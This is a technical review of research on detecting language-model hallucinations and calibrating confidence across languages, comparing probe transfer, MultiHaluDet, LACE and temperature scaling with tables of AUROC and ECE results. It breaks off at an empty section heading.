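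Researchers disagree about what this shared form is, according to a review of earlier work in *Shared Doubt* (Kyriakou, Ulmer and Titov, 2026). Some think models convert other languages into something close to English, work on the question there and translate the result back. They point to experiments in which meaningful words pass through an English-centred form, and to signs that the middle layers represent words from other scripts in Latin letters. Others think the shared form belongs to no particular language. Neurons that respond to a single language sit mostly in the lower and upper layers, and one study found no consistently dominant language in the middle layers. A detector could transfer between languages on either view, but if the first is right, English might be an especially good language to train it in.

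In *Exploring Multilingual Probing in Large Language Models*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) made an early comparison of probe directions across languages. They machine-translated two sets of English text into 15 other languages and trained a separate probe in each language. One set contained true and false statements about which country a city is in, and the other contained opinions about hotels. For a 7-billion-parameter Gemma model, the probes' accuracy on the city statements was 99% in English and German, 76% in Hindi and 54% in Oriya. They also measured the cosine similarity between probe directions, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. In a small Qwen model, the German and French directions for hotel opinions had a similarity above 0.6 with the English direction in most layers, while those for Tamil, Telugu and Oriya mostly stayed below 0.3.

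This suggests that an English probe would do badly in Tamil, but Li and colleagues never tested a probe outside its own language. The low similarities they found may also be partly noise. On the city statements, probes on the same Qwen model were 40% to 47% accurate in Tamil, Telugu and Oriya, no better than guessing. Probes that have found no signal will point in unrelated directions even if the model represents truth the same way in every language.

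Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, studied a direction in Qwen3 32B's activations that separates the model's normal behaviour as an assistant from role-play, rather than one that detects hallucinations. They measured it in 31 languages. Its similarity to the English direction averaged 0.74 and ranged from 0.38 in Swahili to 0.91 in Spanish, with lower values for languages that have less text on the web. Two separate measurements of the Swahili direction had a similarity of 0.89 to each other, so measurement noise explains little of its distance from English. A threshold set in English did not carry over either, because the model's default state was above it in English and below it in all 30 other languages.

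A direction for truth may be shared across languages more or less widely than one for role-play, but the role-play similarities give a rough idea of how much performance a detector could lose in another language. If hidden states vary equally in all directions and a probe with exactly the right direction has an AUROC of 88%, a probe whose direction has a similarity of 0.91 to the right one would have an AUROC of 86%. At a similarity of 0.38, the AUROC would be 67%.

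### A probe trained in French

Kyriakou and colleagues tested transfer directly, on questions without answer options. Their probe takes a weighted average of the hidden states from all layers and applies logistic regression to the result:

$$\bar{h} = \sum_{\ell} \alpha_\ell h_\ell, \qquad \hat{p} = \sigma(v^\top \bar{h} + b)$$

The layer weights $\alpha_\ell$ are positive and add up to one, and the probe learns them together with $v$ and $b$. One version uses the last token of the question, and another uses the last token of the answer. The researchers trained the probe on French answers from Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, then applied it unchanged in English, Spanish, Polish, Russian and Japanese. Training on French let them test the probe on Spanish, a closely related language, and on English, which dominates most models' training data.

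The questions came from two datasets that exist in all six languages. Up to 5,237 were factual questions from MKQA, and 4,215 were exam questions from Global-MMLU that make sense without their multiple-choice options. GPT-4.1 models graded the answers. They agreed with native speakers on 90% of a sample, but in Japanese they rejected more than a third of the answers the speakers had accepted.

These are the results for Qwen3 on MKQA, with the probe reading the answer's last token. Sequence probability is the length-normalised version, which needs no training:

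| | French | English | Spanish | Polish | Russian | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's accuracy | 18% | 26% | 18% | 16% | 13% | 12% |
| AUROC, French-trained probe | 82% | 70% | 82% | 73% | 80% | 64% |
| AUROC, probe trained in the test language | 82% | 78% | 83% | 82% | 79% | 87% |
| AUROC, sequence probability | 80% | 80% | 81% | 82% | 79% | 81% |
| ECE, French-trained probe | 12% | 22% | 20% | 24% | 16% | 16% |
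| ECE, sequence probability | 62% | 54% | 61% | 57% | 62% | 56% |

The French-trained probe ranked Spanish and Russian answers about as well as probes trained in those languages. In Japanese its score dropped by 23 points, although the Japanese-trained probe scored high, which shows that the hidden states contained a strong signal.

That loss did not recur under other conditions, although it looks like a consequence of linguistic distance. With Llama, the French-trained probe had an AUROC of 77% in Japanese, only three points below the Japanese-trained one. When Kyriakou and colleagues trained the probes in English instead, the models' ranking reversed, with 78% in Japanese for Qwen3 and 64% for Llama. A mass-mean probe built from the middle-layer states of Qwen3's French answers reached 83% in Japanese but only 67% in French. Chance may explain some of these differences, because the Japanese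 test set probably contained only about 90 correct answers from Qwen3.

English was no better than French as a training language. French-trained probes had an average AUROC of 75% across both models, both question sets and the four remaining languages, compared with 74% for English-trained probes. This does not support the view that the shared form is English-like, but it does not refute it, since the models might convert French questions into an English-like form too.

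#### Is the probe better than sequence probability?

Sequence probability ranked answers at least as well as the transferred probe. Its AUROC was higher in 12 of the 20 combinations of model, question set and new language, and averaged 77%, compared with 75% for the probe. The reason to prefer the probe is therefore its much better calibration.

However, a low ECE is easy to achieve on these questions. A developer could give every answer a confidence of 18%, which is Qwen3's accuracy in French. The ECE in each language would then be the difference between 18% and Qwen3's accuracy in that language. This difference is 8 points in English, 6 in Japanese and at most 5 in the others. The constant score is better calibrated than the probe in all six languages, but it cannot be used to rank answers.

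The comparison is also uneven because the probe was trained on thousands of marked French answers, which show how often the model is right, while sequence probability used none. Rescaling sequence probability with the same answers would probably remove much of its overconfidence without changing how it ranks the answers. Kyriakou and colleagues suggest such corrections for future work on their probe but did not apply them to either score.

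Their training method may have harmed the probe's calibration. Because there were few correct answers, it gave each one more weight than a wrong answer, about 4.6 times as much for Qwen3 in French. This raises the probe's confidence and could explain part of the 12% error in French itself.

### Two kinds of shift

Kyriakou and colleagues attribute the losses to two kinds of change in the data between training and use. In a covariate shift, the inputs change. For example, Japanese hidden states differ from French ones, so a direction learned in French separates right from wrong answers less cleanly in Japanese. In a prior shift, the share of right answers changes. They propose that covariate shift harms ranking and grows with the distance between the languages, while prior shift harms calibration and grows with the difference in the model's accuracy between them.

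A prior shift, meaning a change in how often the model is right, can harm a probe's calibration without changing how well it ranks answers. Suppose some pattern in the hidden states occurs in 80% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, in both French and Japanese. If the model is right half of the time in French, 80% of the French answers with the pattern are right, so a probe calibrated on French gives them 80% confidence. If the model is right only 20% of the time in Japanese, then 100 answers include 20 right ones, 16 of which have the pattern, and 80 wrong ones, 16 of which also have it. The probe still gives these 32 answers 80% confidence, but only half are right. Its AUROC is the same in both languages because it depends only on how often the pattern occurs among right answers and among wrong ones, and those rates are the same.

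Across all 30 pairs of different languages, Kyriakou and colleagues report that how well a probe ranked answers broadly depended on the linguistic distance between the two languages, while its calibration depended on the difference in the model's accuracy between them. Some of the largest calibration errors do not fit this pattern. Llama's accuracy on MKQA was 27% in French, 24% in Spanish and 17% in Russian, so the French-trained probe should have been better calibrated in Spanish than in Russian. However, its expected calibration error (ECE) was 54% in Spanish and 11% in Russian, although it ranked answers almost equally well in both.

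A covariate shift could also produce this result. If the hidden states of all Spanish answers differ from the French ones by the same amount, the shift adds the same constant to the probe's total for every Spanish answer before that total is converted into a probability. The answers stay in the same order, but every confidence rises or falls. The researchers scaled the hidden states using French averages and applied the same scaling to the other languages, so the method would not remove such a shift. Subtracting each language's own average would show how much of the error comes from the shift, and would require answers in that language but no labels.

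### Removing layers from the probe

To find out which layers the French-trained probe depended on, Kyriakou and colleagues disabled three neighbouring layers at a time and measured the change in performance. In one test, they set the weights of those layers to zero and rescaled the others. In another, they kept the weights but shuffled those layers' contributions among the answers, so part of each answer's score came from an unrelated answer.

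Disabling the middle layers harmed the probe's calibration more in new languages than in French, but harmed its ranking about equally in both. Disabling late layers sometimes improved the probe in new languages, perhaps because those layers contain features specific to French.

A probe that gave every layer equal weight did about as well as one with learned weights, and the same layers mattered most in both. Because neighbouring layers are so similar, a simple average still includes the information from the middle layers. The training language had little effect on the learned weights, which differed less between languages than between training runs with different random starting points.

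The tests support the idea that several languages share a signal in the middle layers. They do not show how well a probe trained only on the last layer would have transferred on the same questions.

### Between English and Arabic

Alansari, Alkhorasani and Luqman (2026), in *CrossHallu*, used a detector that does not look for a direction at all. It builds on HalluShift, an English method that measures how much a model's internal states change from layer to layer while it writes an answer. The detector uses three groups of features:

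1. For hidden states, it takes every second layer and turns each state into positive numbers that add up to one. It then compares each selected layer with the next, using cosine similarity and the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one would have to move the values of one distribution to turn it into the other.
2. It makes the same comparisons for attention weights, which determine how much each token draws on earlier ones.
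3. From the token probabilities, it computes summaries such as the lowest confidence at any step and the number of steps at which even the likeliest token had a probability below 10%.

A small neural network then predicts from these features whether the answer is a hallucination. Because the features measure the amount of change and not its direction, they might transfer between two languages even where the model represents truth along different directions in each.

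The researchers translated TruthfulQA's questions about misconceptions into Arabic and kept 772 that worked in both languages. They tested six models, including ALLaM and SILMA, which specialise in Arabic. GPT-4o marked the answers and agreed with a human annotator on 91% of a sample of 180. These are the average AUROCs over six training runs:

| Model | English only | Arabic only | English to Arabic | Arabic to English |
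|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALLaM 7B | 70% | 65% | 51% | 57% |
| SILMA 9B | 70% | 79% | 43% | 44% |
| Phi-4-mini | 67% | 78% | 78% | 66% |
| Ministral 8B | 72% | 79% | 63% | 66% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 70% | 71% | 67% | 60% |
| Aya 23 8B | 83% | 76% | 73% | 57% |

Alansari and colleagues conclude that the signals transfer for most models. Transfer worked best for Phi-4-mini, with almost no loss in either direction. Aya's detector transferred well from English to Arabic but lost 26 points from Arabic to English. On average, training on English instead of Arabic lowered AUROC in Arabic from 75% to 63%, and training on Arabic instead of English lowered AUROC in English from 72% to 58%. Detectors lost about half of their margin above chance in Arabic and about 60% of it in English.

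The two Arabic-focused models had some of the worst results. For SILMA, the detector scored below 50% in both directions, so it tended to rank wrong answers above right ones. The researchers suggest that models trained on a more balanced mix of languages align English and Arabic better. But there were only six models, and they also differ in size and design, so the results don't establish this.

Small differences in the table mean little, because each test set had only 193 questions. With about 130 wrong answers and 63 right ones, an AUROC of 66% has a margin of error of about eight points. Averaging over six training runs does not reduce this uncertainty, since the test questions stay the same.

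The Arabic results also depend on a correction that a developer might not be able to make. Token probabilities tend to be lower in Arabic, so the researchers adjusted each feature to follow the same bell curve in both languages, fitting the adjustment separately to the training and test features. This needs no labels, but it needs a batch of answers in the new language before the detector can score any of them. The adjustment also hides much of any overall difference in reliability. If a model became less certain about everything in Arabic, the adjusted features would look about as certain as in English. The researchers used ordinary standardisation in the single-language tests, so the measured loss reflects a change of both method and language.

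A second Arabic dataset, HalluScore, allows a comparison between changing the language and changing the questions. On the Arabic version of TruthfulQA, detectors trained on HalluScore had an average AUROC of 68%, compared with 63% for those trained on the English version of the same questions. Changing the language lowered AUROC more on average, though not for every model. HalluScore itself is a weak test of how well detectors rank wrong answers above right ones, because some models got almost every question wrong. Judging from its scores, Phi-4-mini got only about nine of the 206 test questions right.

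### Why did last-layer probes do worse?

Training in English cannot by itself explain why Datta and colleagues' probes failed in other languages. Shelmanov, Fadeeva and colleagues (2025), in *A Head to Predict and a Head to Question*, had already trained detectors on English biographies written by Gemma 2 9B and tested them on biographies in Russian, Chinese and German. Their own detector judges individual claims in a text using attention weights from every layer and the probabilities of the most likely tokens.

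They measured performance by PR-AUC, which is high when a detector finds most of the false claims and raises few false alarms. Random scores get a PR-AUC equal to the share of false claims, so each column needs its own baseline:

| Detector | English | Russian | Chinese | German |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.13 | 0.34 | 0.23 | 0.15 |
| Average token entropy | 0.20 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.22 |
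| SAPLMA (hidden states) | 0.34 | 0.51 | 0.33 | 0.39 |
| Factoscope (hidden states and token rankings) | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.35 | 0.38 |
| Attention weights and token probabilities | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.44 |

All three trained detectors did better than random scores in every language. In Chinese, the two that use hidden states did worse than token entropy, which needs no training. The Factoscope version used the same type of network as the best detector, so its weaker result in Chinese suggests that features affect transfer. Shelmanov and colleagues found that detectors using hidden states overfitted sooner, and suggest that these states contain more information specific to the training topic.

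The four studies differ in nearly every other respect:

| Study | Layers | Tokens | Languages | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Datta and colleagues | Last | First of the answer | English to German, Hindi, Bengali and Urdu | Three kinds of short fact, each with its own probe, and multiple-choice exams |
| Kyriakou and colleagues | Average of all | Last of the question or of the answer | All pairs of French, English, Spanish, Polish, Russian and Japanese | Mixed factual and exam questions without options |
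| Alansari and colleagues | Changes between every second layer | Average over the answer | English and Arabic, both ways | Common misconceptions |
| Shelmanov and colleagues | Attention in all layers | All tokens, with those of the claim marked | English to Russian, Chinese and German | Biographies |

Bengali and Urdu have less training text than Russian or Japanese, but such differences between the test languages are not enough to explain the gap, because results also varied within German. The last-layer probes failed on German facts, while English-trained detectors did well on German biographies.

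Reading the hidden state at an early token does not seem to be the whole reason either. Kyriakou and colleagues tested probes at the last token of the question, which is close to where Datta and colleagues read the hidden state. Their English-trained probes had AUROCs of 61% to 71% on MKQA in the five other languages, on average only three points below probes trained in each language. However, there was less room for a large gap, because even the probes trained in the test language ranked answers only moderately well at that token.

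The use of the last layer is a more plausible cause of the losses, because that layer's hidden state is tied to the next token and therefore to the script of the language. That would fit the small losses on exam questions, where every answer was a letter from A to D. Datta and colleagues used the last layer because earlier tests had shown no gain from other layers, but those tests were in English and so could not reveal a problem with transfer between languages.

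A probe could also transfer by using the type of question as a shortcut, which would work in any language where the model finds the same types easy. About 64% of the MKQA questions ask for an entity such as a person or place, 18% ask for a date, and most of the rest ask for a number or a short phrase. The prompts also had separate instructions for dates and for numbers. The factual probes of Datta and colleagues could not use this shortcut, because each covered only one kind of fact. Measuring AUROC within each type of MKQA question would show how much of the transfer depends on the shortcut.

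Marking errors could also make transfer look worse than it is. A probe trained on German answers can learn which correct names Datta and colleagues' matching rule tends to reject in German, but an English-trained probe cannot, so some of the gap between them may come from the marking rule rather than the model's knowledge. The other three studies used language models as judges, which should make fewer errors of this kind.

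No study has isolated any of these factors. A simple start would be to train English probes on the middle and last layers using Datta and colleagues' questions, with the same token and better marking. This would also test transfer to languages with less text, since the good results so far come from languages with plenty of it. Kyriakou and colleagues expect their probe to do worse in languages that are rarer in training data. Of the four studies, only Datta and colleagues' included such languages, and it tested transfer only with last-layer probes.

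## Does reading many layers solve the problem?

Two recent methods combine many layers to find errors outside English. MultiHaluDet trains a classifier on summaries of the hidden states at 32 layers. LACE averages the probabilities that several layers give to the model's answer. Both did better than the last layer alone in most of their developers' tests. However, MultiHaluDet's results do not show that reading a single layer causes the detection problems in a language like Amharic, and LACE improves calibration more reliably than it improves the ranking of correct answers above wrong ones.

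### How MultiHaluDet works

Alvi, Sayeedi and Sayeedi (2026), in *MULTIHALUDET*, put a question and a candidate answer into one prompt and run it once through Mistral-7B or Llama 2 7B, without changing the model's weights. The method then has six steps:

1. Choose 32 layers, evenly spaced if the model has more. Both of these models have exactly 32, so the method uses every layer.
2. Summarise each layer with statistics of its hidden states, such as their mean, spread, largest and smallest values, and the share of values near zero.
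3. Add features of the whole pass, including the probabilities of the likeliest tokens to follow the answer.
4. Feed the 32 summaries to a small network that looks for patterns at several scales, from single layers to averages over groups of neighbours. An attention mechanism decides how much each layer counts for a given answer.
5. Split the training data into five parts. Train the network on four of them, use it to compute a compact representation of each answer in the fifth, and repeat until every part has had its turn.
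6. Train six standard classifiers on these representations and combine their probabilities $p_m$ with a logistic regression:

$$p = \sigma\Big(\beta_0 + \sum_{m=1}^{6} \beta_m \log\frac{p_m}{1-p_m}\Big)$$

Step 5, called out-of-fold training, takes each training answer's representation from a network that never saw that answer's label. Otherwise, the network could partly memorise its training answers, making their representations look cleaner than those of new answers. For a new answer, the method averages the representations from all five networks. This is an odd choice, because separately trained networks may encode the same feature at different positions in the vector.

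The summaries in step 2 discard the information that an ordinary probe uses. A probe can distinguish the hidden states (3, 1) and (1, 3), but their summaries are identical because they have the same mean, spread and extremes. MultiHaluDet therefore can't use a direction that represents truth. This might help it in languages where that direction differs from the English one, but it could also make it more sensitive to general properties of the text, such as how predictable it is.

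### Results in four languages

Alvi and colleagues used two English question sets, HaluEval and TriviaQA. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash translated the questions and answers into French, Bengali and Amharic, and each translation kept its English label. These are the AUROCs for Mistral-7B:

| Language | HaluEval, MultiHaluDet | HaluEval, best baseline | TriviaQA, MultiHaluDet | TriviaQA, best baseline |
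|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 98.4% | 95.4% | 98.3% | 85.1% |
| French | 96.2% | 92.1% | 95.5% | 81.3% |
| Bengali | 89.1% | 78.4% | 87.6% | 69.2% |
| Amharic | 78.5% | 62.3% | 75.8% | 54.1% |

The results for Llama 2 were similar. On HaluEval, MultiHaluDet's margin above chance was 41% smaller in Amharic than in English, while the best baseline's was 73% smaller.

Alvi and colleagues conclude that detectors based on output confidence or a single layer often fail, particularly outside English. Their evidence about confidence comes only from English, where P(True), average token probability and average entropy had AUROCs between 41% and 50%. For the other languages, they give the best baseline's score without naming the method, which may differ between languages.

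### Where the baseline scores come from

All 26 English baseline scores for Mistral match those in *HD-NDEs* (2025) to the decimal, so Alvi and colleagues seem to have copied them instead of rerunning the methods. *HD-NDEs* used only 1,000 samples from each dataset, and where a question had several possible answers, it chose the right and wrong ones that differed most in wording. MultiHaluDet's wrong answers for TriviaQA came from a separate process, so its 13-point lead on that dataset is over methods that were tested on different answers.

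*HD-NDEs* tested only English, so the baselines for the other languages must come from another source. The best baseline's apparent drop from 95.4% in English to 62.3% in Amharic may therefore partly reflect different data or methods.

The strongest English baseline on HaluEval is also a single-layer method. It tracks the last layer's hidden state from token to token through the answer and reaches an AUROC of 95.4%. *HD-NDEs* also tested this detector on statements about companies, using five layers of a 13-billion-parameter Vicuna model, and its AUROC stayed between 79% and 82%. At the last layer it scored 80%, compared with 68% for SAPLMA, which reads only the final token. In that test, reading more tokens seemed to matter more than the choice of layer.

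### Answers the model did not write

An AUROC below 50% for output confidence in English is surprising, because confidence scores usually work on trivia. When *The Illusion of Progress* tested models on their own TriviaQA answers, perplexity had an AUROC of 63% to 64% for Mistral 7B and 79% to 83% for Llama 3.1 8B. Semantic entropy reached 71% to 77% for Mistral and 83% to 85% for Llama.

The baselines in *HD-NDEs* instead scored answers supplied with the questions. The probability of a supplied answer reflects how closely the text matches what the model would write, which is different from how uncertain the model is when it generates its own answer. A correct answer can have a low probability simply because the model would have worded it differently.

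MultiHaluDet's own TriviaQA test has the same limitation. The correct answers came from the dataset, and the wrong ones came from Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model. If Mistral would confidently name Harbor Beach as the seat of Irion County, a detector has to catch that error to protect Mistral's users. But the test might show Mistral only the correct answer, "Mertzon", and Gemma's wrong guess, "Albemarle", so it wouldn't measure whether the detector catches Mistral's own error.

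Li, Cheng and colleagues (2023) built the question-answering part of *HaluEval* from questions and right answers in an existing dataset, HotpotQA. They had ChatGPT write two wrong answers to each question, meant to sound plausible, and then pick the more convincing one. People labelled only a separate set of 5,000 ChatGPT responses to general requests. Alvi and colleagues wrongly describe HaluEval as 10,000 human-labelled question-answer pairs based on real model outputs.

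The instructions given to ChatGPT allowed a wrong answer to be about five words longer than the right one, a large difference when the right answer is a name. *Chainpoll* (2023) reports that wrong answers averaged 66 characters and right ones 14. About 90% of the right answers had fewer than 25 characters, compared with 5% of the wrong ones. A detector that flags every answer of 25 characters or more would have an AUROC of about 92.5%, higher than SAPLMA's 89.4% on this dataset with Mistral.

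Length could also explain why average token probability scored only 44% on HaluEval with Mistral, because the average tends to be higher for longer answers, and the wrong answers here were longer.

It is less clear how much answer length helped MultiHaluDet. In the HaluEval example that Alvi and colleagues print, which comes from the dataset's dialogue part, the right and wrong replies are about equally long. But in their TriviaQA data and in HaluEval's question-answering part, the right and wrong answers come from different writers. A classifier could do well by recognising the writer's style, some of which would remain after translation.

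A detector that judges supplied answers could still let an open model check the answers of a closed model, whose hidden states are unavailable, much as Mistral checked Gemma's answers. But this is fact-checking, and success at it doesn't show that a detector can tell when a model's own answer is wrong.

A better test would use the same questions but let the model answer them itself. *CHORD* (2026), a later detector, does this with HaluEval. The model sees the question and its source passage but not ChatGPT's wrong answer, which is used only to help grade the model's reply.

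### What do the extra layers add?

Alvi and colleagues removed parts of MultiHaluDet one at a time. These are the AUROCs for Mistral-7B:

| Version | HaluEval | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 98.4% | 98.3% |
| Final layer only | 93.3% | 92.6% |
| All layers, without attention at several scales | 91.5% | 90.8% |
| All layers, without out-of-fold training | 88.7% | 87.4% |

Reading all the layers added five to six points, about half as much as out-of-fold training. However, the version with only the final layer lost less than the version that lacked only the multi-scale attention across layers. It should have lost at least as much, because with a single layer there is no sequence for that attention to examine. This suggests that the figures also reflect how well each version happened to train.

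The full method's scores in this comparison match its English results, and the study gives no breakdown for the other languages, so it can't show whether reading only one layer is the problem in Amharic. If the final-layer version also lost five points in Amharic, it would still score about 73% on HaluEval, compared with 62% for the best baseline. Most of the advantage would then come from the training procedure and the six classifiers. If the final-layer version fell to 60%, the extra layers would account for nearly all of the advantage. Running the final-layer version on the Amharic data would show how much the extra layers contribute.

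A single layer can be enough in Bengali. Datta and colleagues trained probes on the last layer with labelled Bengali answers, and the probes worked well on factual questions.

It is unclear whether MultiHaluDet's classifier also had labelled examples in each language. Alvi and colleagues say it works "without language-specific fine-tuning", but this may mean only that they left the language model's weights unchanged. If they trained the classifier only on English, an AUROC of 78.5% in Amharic would show impressive transfer. If they trained it on thousands of Amharic answers, the result would not be evidence of transfer. If they mixed all four languages, translations of the same question could have been in both the training and the test data, which would inflate the scores.

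They attribute the lower scores in Amharic to the models' poor knowledge of the language. That is plausible, but the data may also have contributed. They cut prompts at a fixed number of tokens, and Amharic takes far more tokens than English, so some Amharic prompts may have lost their endings. Translation errors are another possible cause. They checked 100 items per language in each dataset and judged 96% of them correct. Native speakers checked the Bengali, but the French and Amharic checks relied on translating the text back into English, which can hide errors if the second translation undoes them.

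### Averaging the better-calibrated layers

LACE, the Language-Aware Confidence Ensemble, is much simpler. Zhou and colleagues designed it to exploit their finding that calibration outside English often peaks before the last layer. They take labelled questions in a language $k$, measure the ECE at every layer and keep the layers that do better than the last layer, $L$. The confidence in an answer $\hat{y}$ is the average probability that those layers give it:

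$$G_k = \{\ell : \text{ECE}_\ell^{(k)} < \text{ECE}_L^{(k)}\}, \qquad \text{conf}(x) = \frac{1}{|G_k|}\sum_{\ell \in G_k} p_\ell(\hat{y})$$

If three selected layers assign probabilities of 20%, 30% and 40% to the last layer's answer, the confidence in that answer is 30%. The model computes those layers' hidden states anyway, so the method adds little time.

LACE can also be combined with a standard correction. Temperature scaling divides the logits by a constant. Isotonic regression fits a rising series of steps that maps each confidence to the accuracy observed at that level. These are average results for multiple-choice exam questions in 15 languages, including English:

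| Method | LLaMA3, ECE | LLaMA3, AUROC | Aya, ECE | Aya, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last layer | 22.4% | 64.1% | 24.4% | 68.3% |
| Last layer with isotonic regression | 20.2% | 63.5% | 9.2% | 68.1% |
| One earlier layer for all languages | 14.3% | 71.4% | 17.6% | 66.7% |
| Average of several layers, same for all languages | 11.8% | 73.9% | 13.1% | 68.6% |
| LACE | 6.0% | 72.9% | 11.4% | 68.4% |
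| LACE with isotonic regression | 3.1% | 69.1% | 3.5% | 67.1% |

LACE greatly improved calibration in both models, but improved ranking only in LLaMA3. On reading-comprehension questions, AUROC rose from 69% to 76% for LLaMA3 but fell from 73% to 70% for Aya. Choosing layers separately for each language also lowered ECE without improving AUROC. LLaMA3's AUROC on the exam questions was slightly higher when every language used the same layers.

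The comparison of ECEs gives LACE an advantage because Zhou and colleagues fitted its correction separately for each language, but fitted a single correction for all languages to the last layer. Correcting the last layer separately for each language would need the same labelled answers and might achieve much of the same improvement in ECE. But it could not raise AUROC in any language, because these corrections essentially preserve the order of the answers. LLaMA3's gain of nine points in AUROC must therefore come from the earlier layers.

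Isotonic regression gave the lowest ECE but reduced LLaMA3's AUROC by almost four points. It fits a step function, so all answers on the same step get the same confidence and the score can no longer rank them. A developer who wants to withhold doubtful answers might prefer LACE with temperature scaling, which had an ECE of 4.3% and an AUROC of 73.4%.

The Brier score improved more modestly. For LLaMA3, LACE lowered it from 0.230, the score for the last layer's confidence, to 0.205. Giving every answer a confidence equal to LLaMA3's accuracy in that language would score about 0.235, so the last layer's confidence was hardly better than this constant and LACE was moderately better.

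In the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, LACE lowered the ECE from 23.5% to 6.1% and raised the AUROC from 65% to 79%. But a single earlier layer, the same for all languages, had an AUROC of 85%, so for ranking in that model, using one well-chosen layer worked better than averaging many.

The gains were smaller on factual questions without answer options. With LLaMA3, LACE reduced the average ECE in languages other than English from 25.7% to 21.1%, but the ECE in English rose from 15.5% to 18.2%. On mathematics problems, it reduced the ECE in languages other than English from 38.4% to 19.3%. Zhou and colleagues compared only ECE in these tests, so the results do not show whether LACE helps separate correct answers from hallucinations when a model writes freely.

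LACE needs labelled answers in every language, and the main tests used 1,000 per language. With 500, it chose nearly the same layers as with 1,000 (an overlap of 0.88, where 1 means identical). The overlap fell to 0.65 with 200 answers and 0.51 with 100. Zhou and colleagues measured only how much the choice of layers changed, so it's unclear how much calibration would worsen with so few labels.

The labels should also come from similar questions. When Zhou and colleagues chose layers using reading-comprehension questions and used those layers on exam questions, LLaMA3's ECE fell only from 22.2% to 15.6%, about 40% of the improvement they got by choosing layers with labelled exam questions.

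### Ranking, calibration and rival methods

The two methods solve different problems, so their scores are not comparable:

| | MultiHaluDet | LACE |
|---|---|---|
| Answers judged | Supplied with the question | The model's own |
| What it reads from each layer | Statistics of the hidden states | Probability of the answer |
| Labelled answers in the test language | Unclear | 1,000 in the main tests |
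| Demonstrated improvement | Ranking (AUROC) | Calibration; ranking in Llama models but not in Aya |

Alvi and colleagues describe MultiHaluDet's probabilities as calibrated because of how the final step combines them, but they report only AUROC, which does not measure calibration. The final step would calibrate the probabilities only for data like its training data, so they could be far off in a new language.

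No other group appears to have replicated MultiHaluDet's multilingual results, but an earlier system provides some independent support for reading several layers. *Deloitte (Drocks) at SemEval-2025 Task 3* describes an entry in the Mu-SHROOM competition, which used real model outputs. The system feeds features from various layers of a language model into a small network that labels each token as hallucinated or not. It finished in the top ten in 13 of the 14 languages and first in French. But it also generates additional context to help judge the answer, so we can't tell from its ranking how much the layers contributed.

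*Detecting Hallucination in Large Language Models Through Deep Internal Representation Analysis* presents MHAD, a detector that uses selected neurons and layers instead of summarising every layer. It selects those that respond most clearly to hallucinations at the start and end of an answer, then feeds only those to a classifier. MHAD outperformed existing detectors on several models. This fits the result from the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, where one well-chosen layer ranked answers better than an average of many.

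A detector may not need access to the model's layers. *When Models Lie, We Learn* (2025) introduced PsiloQA, a dataset in 14 languages. GPT-4o wrote questions from Wikipedia passages, other models answered them without seeing the passages, and GPT-4o marked the parts of each answer that conflicted with its own answer. Small text-reading models fine-tuned on these marked answers were the best detectors, outperforming uncertainty scores. They need only the text, so they can also check answers from closed models.

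## What can be done for a language with few labelled examples?

A developer with a few hundred labelled answers in a language can usually set a workable confidence threshold for it. In tests by Du and colleagues, thresholds based on 200 labelled items brought the accuracy of accepted answers within half a point of the target on average. LACE used 1,000 labelled items in its main tests. Other methods need no labelled answers in the language because they do part of the work in English or check answers against a text, but their results are less consistent.

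### Recalibrating for each language

Temperature scaling divides every logit by the same constant $T$ before the softmax:

$$p_v = \frac{e^{z_v/T}}{\sum_u e^{z_u/T}}$$

A value of $T$ above 1 lowers the model's confidence, and a value below 1 raises it. Developers usually choose the $T$ that gives the correct options in a labelled sample the highest probability overall. Because $T$ is the only number to fit, a small sample can be enough.

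With two options, the probability of the first is $\sigma((z_1 - z_2)/T)$. Setting $T$ to 2 turns a confidence of 95% into 81% and one of 80% into 67%. A larger difference between the logits still gives a higher confidence, so the ranking of answers and the AUROC stay the same.

When questions have more than two options, changing the temperature $T$ can slightly change how they rank by confidence. Suppose that in question A only one option is close to the leading one, 2 logits below it, while in question B three options are each 4 logits below the leading one. Raising $T$ from 1 to 2 lowers confidence from 88% to 73% for A and from 95% to 71% for B, so A then ranks above B.

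In a two-way decision, temperature scaling also can't move a probability across 50%. If a model gives its answers a P(True) of 70% in a language where only 30% of them are right, even a very large $T$ lowers the 70% only to about 50%. Adding a constant to the log-odds as well would fix this, but it means fitting a second number.

Du and colleagues measured how many labels these corrections need, using decision models, which return a probability for each option on a list. The thresholds aimed for 95% accuracy among accepted answers. These are averages over 25 models:

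| Labelled items from the language | Accuracy of accepted answers, 13 languages | Same, Tamil | ECE, 13 languages | ECE, Tamil |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, no correction | – | – | 4.1% | 5.0% |
| None, English threshold or temperature | 92.6% | 90.0% | 3.8% | 3.9% |
| 50 | 93.7% | 93.4% | 4.1% | 4.0% |
| 100 | – | – | 3.5% | 3.4% |
| 200 | 94.7% | 94.5% | 3.2% | 3.0% |
| 500 | 94.9% | 94.8% | 2.9% | 2.7% |

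The average ECE does not show how much the results differed between models. For the 21 models built on Gemma 4 or Qwen3.8, a temperature fitted on 500 English items lowered ECE outside English to about 3.0%, and a temperature fitted in the language itself needed about 100 labels to do as well. For the two models built on Qwen3.5, the English temperature raised ECE from 4.8% to 13.6%, and one fitted on 500 labels in the language still raised it to 8.9%. A temperature of 1 would have kept it at 4.8%, so the fitting presumably optimised some measure other than ECE. A developer should therefore set aside some labelled answers to check that a correction helps.

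The threshold results are averages over 200 random samples of labels. A developer has only one sample, which may give a much worse threshold than the average. The models chose their answers from fixed options, so free-text answers could need more labels.

Choosing another base model can help more than adding training examples in the target language to a weak one. Du and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.8 and Gemma 4 on 24,000 items each. Qwen3.8 lost 19.6 points of accuracy in Tamil, but only 13.9 when Tamil items replaced 2,000 of the English ones. Gemma 4 lost 4.6 points without any Tamil items.

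### Reasoning in English

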